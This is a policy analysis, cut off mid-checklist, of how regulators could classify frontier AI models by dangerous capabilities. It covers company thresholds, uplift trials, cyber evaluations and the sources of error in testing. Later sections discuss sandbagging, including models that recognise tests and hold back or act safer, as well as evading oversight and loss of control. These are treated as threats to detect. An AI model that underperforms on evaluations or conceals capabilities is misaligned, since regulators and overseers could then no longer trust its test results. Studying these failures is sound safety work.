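A regulator can group capabilities by the harm they could enable instead of measuring general ability. A model falls into a category if it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, regardless of its score on competition mathematics. The American order of June 2026 does this only for hacking.

AI companies have used categories based on dangerous capabilities for longer than regulators have. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies and names capability thresholds as a common element. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these policies served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

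### The four risks in the EU's code

The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, one of the six Joint Research Centre studies, describes them from the code's third draft, and the final version kept the same four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model makes it easier for someone to carry out an attack with such weapons or to cause an accident.
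- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the behaviour of the people it targets, especially over long conversations, and causes significant harm on a large scale.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer oversee or control a model that acts by itself.

Each risk depends on several general abilities. A long cyberattack, for example, takes planning, reasoning and technical knowledge, so a model's level in any one of these doesn't show whether it can carry out the attack. Testing the model on the attack itself does show this, but only specialists can design a good test. Vanschoren recommends cybersecurity experts for one group and biologists for another.

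Loss of control fits least well into a category based on capabilities, because it also depends on propensity. A model's ability to copy itself to other computers causes no harm unless the model tries to use it or someone tells it to.

### What the companies' thresholds cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one at the Critical level could open a new route. Google DeepMind has "critical" levels for severe harm and lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

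| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training; separately, replaces scarce world-class experts | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or completes the engineering without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources; includes radiological and nuclear weapons |
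| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: attacks well-defended systems without people | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Handled outside the framework | Exploratory threshold |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | High: like giving each researcher a capable assistant. Critical: fivefold speed-up, or a superhuman research agent | Substantially speeds up progress; separately, replaces any research team |
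| Loss of control | Could carry out sabotage, given wide access and heavy reliance on it | Under research | Could evade basic oversight |

The companies disagree about which dangers to list. Anthropic, the maker of Mythos, has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for research, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to the company's usage rules and misuse investigations. A regulator that required companies to follow their own lists would therefore not fully cover the EU's four risks.

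They also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 sets a far lower threshold, so a model that could help someone kill 200 people would pose a catastrophic risk under that law but might not meet OpenAI's definition.

The thresholds for AI research are the most numerical, though Google DeepMind gives no number. Anthropic's requires progress at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. If models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure, they would have to become 81 times better. OpenAI's Critical level requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. If AI tripled the pace of research, it could cross Anthropic's threshold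 but not OpenAI's.

These numbers are hard to use in a law that has to classify a model before release. Google DeepMind's threshold for faster progress applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up development, so the company can't know whether a model meets it until its researchers have worked with the model for a while. Anthropic also asks whether automation plausibly caused much of the speed-up. The dispute over why OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026 suggests that this question could take a long time to settle.

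The companies mostly avoid the EU's moving standard by comparing what a person can do with the model to what a person could do with a fixed set of earlier tools. For weapons, OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares against the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares against having no generative AI. A model that crosses one of these thresholds therefore stays above it when better models appear.

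### The words of one threshold

OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack is more specific than most. One way a model can reach it is to produce "functional" zero-day exploits of "all severity levels", working "without human intervention" against many real systems that are both "hardened" and "critical". A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. Testers could measure about half of what these terms describe.

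| Words | How to check them |
|---|---|
| "functional" | Run the exploit and see whether it works |
| "zero-day" | Look for the flaw in public records and ask the software's maker |
| "all severity levels" | Use the security industry's severity scores |
| "without human intervention" | Record whether anyone helps during the attempt |
| "many" | Judgement, since the framework gives no number |
| "hardened" | Judgement, since it lists no required defences |
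| "critical" | Judgement, unless a law supplies a list of systems |

A regulator could remove the judgement by setting the threshold at, say, working exploits for at least 5 of 20 named systems with all current security updates. A developer could then determine exactly whether its model met the threshold. But someone would still have to decide that five exploits made a model dangerous, and a model might do better on those 20 systems than on others like them.

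On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first model to do so. Two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra to the public with stronger protections against harmful use.

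eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the assessment used both benchmarks and tests led by experts. In one test, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them to escape the sandbox, the sealed area where a browser runs code it doesn't trust. In another, it combined flaws in a hardened operating system to gain more control than it should have had. These results are easy to check. Whether they and OpenAI's other evidence amount to "many" systems is a judgement, and OpenAI made it about its own product.

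### Four kinds of test

Testers use four main methods, and the more realistic ones generally cost more.

A question set tests a model's knowledge, for example whether it can spot the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Running it on every model takes few resources, but an attacker needs more than knowledge of a procedure.

A task suite tests what a model can do. For cyberattacks, the usual tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. A longer version, called a cyber range, simulates a whole network.

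In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists look for dangerous abilities without a fixed script. They can find abilities that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. But two teams may look in different places, so their results are harder to compare than benchmark results.

An uplift trial compares the work of people who have the model with that of people who don't. This test comes closest to measuring what most of the weapons thresholds describe, which is how much a model helps somebody. It is also the slowest, because testers must recruit people and wait for them to finish.

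### A biological trial

The research organisation Active Site ran an uplift trial with 153 novices from June to August 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It randomly assigned the novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone, and then had them attempt laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic code.

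Hardly anyone in either group completed the workflow. About four people (5.2%) succeeded with language models and about five (6.6%) without. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other, but even this could plausibly have been chance (p = 0.059).

The researchers also pooled results across the tasks and estimated that language models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have somewhat reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists. It can't establish whether the models gave "significant" help, as Anthropic's threshold puts it, because nobody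 has said whether 1.4 times is significant.

The trial's control group also had the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. By the time the results came out, developers had released stronger models. OpenAI had set out stronger safeguards without waiting for such evidence. It did so in June 2025, the month the trial began, because its models were approaching the High level for biology.

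### Two assessments of Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute published the first major assessment of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In its tests, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so the result understates what it could do with more computing.

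The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones because nobody defended it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but did not conclude that it could defeat strong defences. Under OpenAI's thresholds, this result would be weak evidence that the model had reached the Critical level, because the targets were not hardened.

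In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about 15 cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploiting flaws, into one score using a version of Epoch's capabilities index. On that score, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

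Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had thought the two models were about equal. Several earlier benchmarks had become too easy to show a difference between them, and some testers had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. A legal test would have to specify which version of a model counts.

No benchmark for finding software flaws still left the best models room to improve, so Epoch AI looked at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview on their own software. Their reports of high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for these partners included up to $100 million in free use of its models, so part of the rise may have come from more spending on the search.

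Other evidence supports the same conclusion. According to the start-up AISLE, small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter.

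"Cyber capability" is therefore too broad for a single threshold. A model that only finds flaws may help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can fix the flaws while attackers still have to work out how to use them. A law aimed at preventing attacks would do better to test exploitation and complete attacks separately from discovery. Being seven months ahead of a trend shows how fast the ability is growing, not whether the model is dangerous, since a model exactly on the trend could also be above a dangerous level.

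### A general test first, then a dangerous one

Expert probing and human trials cost too much to run on every model. Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" for the EU's systemic-risk category, based on both a model's general capability and its results on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harms.

The testing has two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take a fairly cheap set of general capability benchmarks and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated chats with users. A model with low general capability and no warning signs would usually need no more tests. Models above the threshold and models meant for sensitive areas, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would also take the more expensive tests for CBRN risks, cyber offence and manipulation.

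The design saves money, but it partly undermines the reason for having a second trigger. Vanschoren argues that safety benchmarks can identify a dangerous model that is not among the strongest in general. Suppose a developer trains a modest general-purpose model on a large amount of virology. If it scores below the general threshold, raises no warning sign on manipulation or control, and isn't meant for a sensitive area, no one would give it the biological tests. A regulator could close most of this gap by adding short, inexpensive question sets on biology and hacking to the first tier.

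The study also leaves open how the two triggers combine. If a model must meet both, the virology model stays out of the category even if somebody tests it. If either is enough, the category includes the virology model, but also very capable models that show no specific danger. The second rule fits the AI Act better, because high capability is already enough under the literal reading of Article 51.

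Another difficulty is that safety benchmarks can measure a model's safeguards instead of its capabilities. AI Luminate, one of the study's main examples, tests whether a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal content, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. A developer could improve the score by training the model to refuse more often, without removing any dangerous knowledge. Under the Commission's guidelines, safeguards don't take a model out of the category, so a benchmark used for classification would have to test what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

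Hardly any suitable tests exist for manipulation or loss of control. Vanschoren's examples for manipulation include a game in which one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money, which is very different from changing the behaviour of a large population. For loss of control, the study uses METR's time horizon. A long horizon makes escape from human control more feasible but doesn't show that a model would attempt it.

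### When testers cannot rule it out

A test can prove that a model has an ability more easily than it can prove that the model lacks it. If a model fails all n attempts at a task, the highest success rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%, and a single attempt at a cyber range can use 100 million tokens. For example, the AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a range called Cooling Tower, but Epoch AI later cited three successes in ten attempts for the version given to partners.

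This is one reason the companies take precautions before they are sure. Google DeepMind's threshold for loss of control applies when, without further precautions, the company "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control. OpenAI acted on the same basis on 7 August, when it paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. That decision also followed the Hugging Face break-in.

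"Cannot rule out" works well as a trigger for precautions that a developer can later drop. OpenAI, for example, took only 25 days to replace its doubt about Astra with a finding. But the standard works badly as the permanent boundary of a legal category, because testers will be able to rule out less as models improve. Eventually every leading model will be in the category, and it will no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. A regulator could impose security measures and more testing when a dangerous capability can't be ruled out, but require positive evidence of the capability before delaying a release for months.

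Either rule leaves a lot of discretion to whoever interprets the tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A commentary on its framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It also writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must justify their models' safety, which would take that decision away from Anthropic itself.

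### Dangers that nobody listed

A category built from a list of hazards covers only what is on the list. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if the harm is plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and if testers can measure the capability behind it. The measurement requirement is sensible for a company that wants clear rules, but a danger without a good test doesn't get a threshold. The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy also tends to exclude slow damage, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections.

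A model below the threshold can also pose a listed danger. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and OpenAI has stated that Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The models that did break in were therefore outside that category.

Unlike tests for specific hazards, general capability scores would probably flag a very capable model before anyone knew what harm it might do, but they can't show which harm to prepare for. A law could require broad measures, such as incident reports and protection against theft, for models above a general capability threshold. It could then use hazard tests to decide on specific measures, such as checking the identity of users who ask about pathogens.

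### Setting the threshold by risk

A model can have a dangerous capability without causing harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) discusses the more direct approach of stating how much risk is acceptable. For example, a rule might set the maximum number of percentage points by which a model may raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage.

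Such a rule makes legislators state what they are trying to prevent and how much of it they will tolerate, and it lets them compare AI with other dangerous technologies. It also accounts for safeguards and for how many people would misuse the model, which a capability threshold does not.

The objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt some attack, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The model causes one extra successful attack every five years. But the number of groups might be 10 or 1,000, and the chance of success with the model might be 0.12% or 0.5%. The estimate then ranges from one extra successful attack every 500 years to four a year. A developer and a regulator could look at the same test results and reach opposite conclusions without either making an error.

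Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept this objection for now. They recommend that companies define an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions about particular models. They also think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The compromise still depends on uncertain estimates, and if they are wrong, the capability threshold will be too. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", already contains such an estimate but gives no figures. If a regulator made the estimate once, in public, others could challenge it before it was applied to a particular model, and developers would then only have to test for the capability. The regulator would have to repeat the estimate as defences change, because the same hacking skill does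 less damage once power grid owners have fixed their software.

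## Deciding what is tested, and detecting false results

A trained network can't do anything until someone connects it to software that feeds it questions and passes on its answers, so every capability test measures the combined system. A law with a capability threshold has to specify which system counts, and a regulator has to judge whether the reported score is right.

### How the setup changes the score

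Sun and colleagues define a model largely by its trained parameters, or weights. Their definition therefore includes adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model to specialise it. It does not include the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

Filters that block dangerous requests are harder to classify, because many of them are trained networks too. Sun and colleagues call them "maybe" part of the model in one place and part of the system in another. Treating them as part of the system is more useful to a regulator, since a developer can switch a filter off without changing the model's weights.

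Ansari describes three ways capability has moved from training to use. Models do more computation for each answer, software gives them tools and a memory, and compression lets strong models run on consumer hardware.

More computing usually improves a model's results, as it did in the British tests of Mythos Preview's hacking, but not always. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally listed "max effort" as Fable 5's best setting on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business. Two days later Anthropic corrected this to "high effort". A tester who had used only the top setting would have understated what the model could do.

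A model's speed also affects how much it can do in a test with a time limit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly. In a ten-hour test, a model in this mode could produce as many tokens as it would otherwise produce in 25 hours. A law that limits the length of a test should therefore state the limit in tokens as well as hours.

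### The model or the system

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields have to apply for access.

The safeguards can lower scores even on harmless tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the previous version, reports figures from Anthropic's table. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The cyber safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks weren't about cybersecurity.

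Something similar had happened in July, when Fable 5 returned after the American export controls and users complained that it had become less intelligent. Outside testers took a day to find that its weights hadn't changed. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, was passing the hardest tasks to another model, Opus 4.8, so anyone who tested Fable on those tasks was partly measuring Opus.

Suppose a law covered everything that scores at least 80% on some test, and Mythos scored 82% and Fable 77%. The law would cover only Mythos if it applied to systems, but would cover both if it applied to models.

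There are good reasons to test the model rather than the system built around it. A thief who steals the weights gets the model without its filters, and a user may find a way around them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also do not let safeguards take a model out of the systemic-risk category. One model can be part of thousands of products, so classifying every system separately would be a huge amount of work.

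The case for testing the whole system is that people use systems, and some of the capability comes from the software around the model. Ansari argues that a modest model can become a powerful agent once it has tools and a lasting memory. Burden and colleagues also think that testers should look beyond the model, because the EU's definition of a general-purpose model refers to the products that developers could build with it. They leave open how much of the surrounding software should count.

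The best rule is probably to classify the model, but to test it with the safeguards off in the most capable system that testers can reasonably assemble. Duties can then differ between systems. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so a duty to protect the weights from theft makes equal sense for both, while a duty to check who the users are makes more sense for Mythos.

This rule has a weakness, because the "most capable system" changes over time. A year later, another company could write better software for the model and push it over the threshold without changing its weights. The model's developer might not know, and the software company might not think of itself as an AI developer. A law could require a new test whenever someone publishes a setup that performs much better than the one in the official result.

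Developers' documents don't establish what a test covered. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI called its GPT-3 document a "Model Card" but has used "System Card" since GPT-4, and that Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes the product's safety filters. They recommend that a company selling a model with filters keep all the duties of a model provider, whatever it calls the package.

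### When a changed model counts as a new one

Developers and their customers keep changing models after testing. Under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a change counts as substantial if the provider hadn't planned for it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This rule doesn't work for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another of the Joint Research Centre studies, propose basing the decision on how much the model's behaviour has changed. Some changes can't matter, such as storing the model in a different file format or running it on different chips with identical results. Better prompts and tools can improve performance, but they don't change the model. Four kinds of change do:

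- fine-tuning, which includes distillation
- unlearning, which removes knowledge
- pruning, which removes parts of the network
- quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory

The study's first approach is to measure the change in behaviour directly, for example by comparing the two models' ADeLe levels in the four cognitive domains. Suppose the original model has levels of 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 and 4.0, and the altered model has 4.2, 4.1, 4.0 and 4.6. The differences are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference (0.6) because, when a model is changed gradually, the sums for each step add up to the sum for the whole change, as long as no step reverses an earlier one.

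That property is useful against a developer who splits a big change into small ones. If the limit were 0.5, three updates of 0.3 each would all pass if each were compared with the version just before it. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the last fully tested one.

The sum has two drawbacks for a category meant to identify dangerous models. It treats losses like gains, so a compressed model that had become weaker by a total of 0.9 would count as new. It can also miss narrow changes. None of the four domains measures knowledge, so a model fine-tuned on virology might have almost the same profile as before. The study notes that fine-tuning can add or remove such knowledge, but leaves the question of how this affects systemic risk to others.

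The other direct method compares the models' answers question by question. It uses a measure called CAPA, for multiple-choice tests:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how much the two models agree, based on the probability each gives to every option, and c_exp is how much two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the two models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always choose the same option with complete certainty.

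CAPA can mislead a regulator when a model is unsure. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% on every question and each of three wrong answers 10%, its agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52 (0.7² + 0.3² / 3), so CAPA is 0, as if the model and its copy were unrelated. Real models would rarely score that low because they are surer of some answers than others, but a regulator would still have to compare the original model with itself first. A simpler version of CAPA avoids the problem by counting only the chosen answers, but it predicts changes in behaviour less well.

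The two methods can disagree. A modified model might fail the same number of questions as before, but different ones, which changes CAPA but not the profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles for general-purpose models because they capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of test.

Their second, cheaper approach uses proxies for the change, such as the cost of the modification, its compute, or the amount and variety of its data. Before relying on a proxy, researchers would have to apply one method of modification at many strengths and check how well the proxy predicts the change in profile. For quantisation, they might store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and test each version. The study describes these experiments but doesn't carry them out, and it leaves all the thresholds to policymakers.

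### The Commission's one-third rule

The European Commission already uses training compute as a proxy for how much a modification changes a model. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly affect the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission expects this when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Heron, the imaginary model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would be 4 × 10^24 operations.

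A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities, and the company that made it must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties.

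The Commission made the rule relative to the size of the original because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The threshold looks far too high for detecting changes in capability because, as Heim and Koessler pointed out, a little extra training can improve a model a great deal. A company could improve Heron this way and stay far below one third. The Commission could still find that a small modification had caused a significant change, but the company would have had little warning.

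The original developer is treated differently, because its later work on a model doesn't legally create a new one. If Fable 5.2 came from the same main pretraining run as Fable 5.1, the two are legally the same model. This keeps the developer's duties in force through every update, but the updated model can be much more capable than the version that was tested.

Distilled models fit these rules badly. If a developer distils its own large model, the small one could arguably count as a further stage of the large one. If another company trains a small model on the large one's answers, it is unclear which model that company has modified, since the weights come from the small model and much of the behaviour comes from the large one.

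A category based on measured capability makes this less of a problem, because testing the small model determines its category whether or not the model is legally new. The status of a modified model then matters mainly for deciding who has to pay for the test and when. A regulator could require a short retest when a modification exceeds a low compute limit, and a full retest if the short one shows a large change in results.

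### Which way the errors push

Even a test of the right object can give the wrong result. Six kinds of error are especially important near a threshold.

| Source of error | Where it usually pushes the model | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Out of the category | Scores are still rising at the limit on tokens or attempts |
| Questions seen in training | Into the category | The model does much better on published questions than on new ones |
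| Mislabelled questions | Out, if the model is strong | Several strong models give the same "wrong" answer |
| Sampling noise | Either way | Another run gives a different result |
| Developer holds the model back | Out | The official score is lower than the advertised one |
| Model holds back when it recognises a test | Out | The model does better on realistic tasks than on obvious tests |

Most of these errors make a model look weaker than it is, so they won't cancel out. A regulator should therefore be more cautious about a score just below the threshold than about one just above it.

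Developers have reasons to want high scores, which attract customers, and low scores, which help them avoid legal duties. A developer could advertise a result from its best setup and send the regulator one from a poor setup, and both could be accurate. A simple defence is for the regulator to treat the highest score a developer has published as evidence of what the model can do, and to make the developer explain any lower score.

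That defence works best for coding or mathematics, where customers compare scores. Customers rarely choose a chatbot for its ability to help with biological weapons, so a developer loses no sales by scoring badly on that test. Finding software flaws is an exception among dangerous capabilities, because security teams will pay for it.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance. It can fail because of a missing tool, a poor instruction or a limit on answer length. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored below random guessing because of such a failure.

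Problems of this kind were less obvious in a trial of Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the trial. Participants had 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios. In the scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

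The teams also reported serious practical problems, which Anthropic attributed to the product and its tools, and not necessarily to the model. The low feasibility scores may therefore understate what a team with better software could do. But Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were, which a better interface wouldn't necessarily fix.

Testers can check for weak elicitation by trying several setups and increasing the budget until the score levels off, but this gets expensive. At the 5.2 models' normal prices, 100 million tokens cost between $800 (all input) and $4,000 (all output). Putting a model's success rate below 1% on one task takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures, which would cost between $240,000 and $1.2 million at 100 million tokens each.

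### Leaked and mislabelled questions

Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident.

A few leaked questions can be enough to change a model's category. In the example by Hobbhahn and colleagues, Mistral Large needed four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond to enter the category. It got 58% of the questions wrong, so memorising the answers to seven random questions would have given it about four more correct answers.

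Test designers often put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find them and leave them out of training. This only helps if developers look for the string and nobody copies the questions without it. A better check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model gets 85% on the published questions and 70% on the new ones, most of the gap is probably due to memorization. Changing names and numbers in the old questions takes less work, but a model that has learned how to solve a particular question will still have an advantage.

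Mislabelled questions have a wrong official answer, or a scoring program that rejects a correct one. They lower the scores of strong models the most. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong and each question has four options, a model that truly gets 95% right will score about 90%, while one that truly gets 30% right will still score almost 30%. The errors therefore shrink the differences between the best models, and a frontier threshold would fall within that range of scores.

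Experts can find most mislabelled questions by rechecking the ones that strong models fail. Mislabelled questions also help reveal contamination. A model that reasons well should give different answers from the wrong official ones, so if it matches nearly all of them, it was probably trained on the answer key.

People can mislabel results as well as questions. When Anthropic corrected the Vending-Bench setting, it also changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the same document. A regulator who relied on the first version would have attributed Fable's results to Mythos, the less restricted system.

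### Sampling noise and selective reporting

A test uses a limited number of questions and often only a few attempts at each, so luck affects the score. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, three attempts will all fail in about a third of cases. More questions and attempts reduce this error, and a confidence interval shows how large the remaining error could be.

Random variation in test scores can become bias when someone chooses which results to report. Suppose repeated runs of a test vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of five runs will then be about 2.3 points below the true average, and the highest about 2.3 points above it. A developer could send the regulator the lowest score and advertise the highest without altering either. The law should require developers to state in advance how many runs they will make, and to report all of them.

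### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The developer controls which version of the model the testers get and how much effort goes into preparing it, so the developer can produce a low score by interfering with the model or by not trying very hard. Deliberately low effort is difficult to distinguish from an honest but weak attempt to draw out the model's capabilities, so a law should specify how much effort is enough instead of making the regulator prove what the developer intended.

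Products in other industries have been designed to behave differently during tests. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Tests on ordinary roads revealed the difference. The closest equivalent for AI is to test the same model that customers use.

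A model might also sandbag without its developer's knowledge. Test questions often look artificial, and models learn from a lot of text about AI testing, so a model may recognise a test and behave differently. If it performs worse than it could, the test understates its capability. If it only behaves more safely than usual, its capability score may be accurate, but a test of its propensities makes it look safer than it is.

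Developers already look for signs that a model has detected a test. Mowshowitz's review of the 5.2 system card includes sections on whether the model mentions being graded and on its ability to evade oversight. A mention of the test is useful evidence, but the lack of one proves little, because the model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

Another approach is to give the model two sets of equally difficult tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If it succeeds at 60% of 200 test-like tasks and 75% of 200 realistic ones, the gap is more than three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a 5-point gap with reasonable confidence would take over 700 tasks of each kind. The method fails if the model recognises both sets as tests.

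Testers can also train the model briefly on similar tasks, since this may bring out an ability it hasn't shown. None of these checks can prove that a model isn't holding back, so a regulator should give more weight to a low score if testers have tried several of them.

### Prescribed conditions, hidden questions and audits

A regulator can prevent many of these errors by prescribing the model version, tools, instructions, number of attempts and token limit for each test, and by requiring that safeguards be turned off. This makes results comparable and leaves the developer less room to choose a poor setup. But one standard setup won't suit every model, so the regulator should also let developers and outside testers submit results from other setups, and use the highest reproducible score.

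Hidden test sets protect against contamination and make it harder for a developer to train a model to fail particular questions. But secrecy also prevents developers from checking where their models stand in advance, as with the American order's classified benchmark. Publishing a practice set of the same difficulty would solve most of this problem. Hidden questions may also leak during testing if they pass through the developer's computers, so the regulator would need either a secure place to run the model or a steady supply of new questions.

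Independent testers can repeat a sample of each developer's results, including some the developer can't predict. The discovery in July that Fable was passing tasks to Opus shows that outsiders can sometimes find a problem in a day with only ordinary access. They need deeper access to test an unreleased version or find out which runs a company left unreported.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors access to company information, including training processes, internal records and staff. The auditors would choose their own measures instead of just checking the ones the company prefers. They would have to disclose financial ties to the company and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

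The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI in general. Level 2, which gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's word, is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Only level 4 would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. For now, an audit can make sandbagging riskier for a developer but can't rule it out.

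The paper also recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and that they expire when those conditions change. A classification could likewise name the version and setup behind its score, and require a new test after a major update to either.

### A checklist for a reported result

1. Which version of the model did the testers use, and which safeguards were on?
2. What tools, instructions and software did it have, and how many tokens and attempts?
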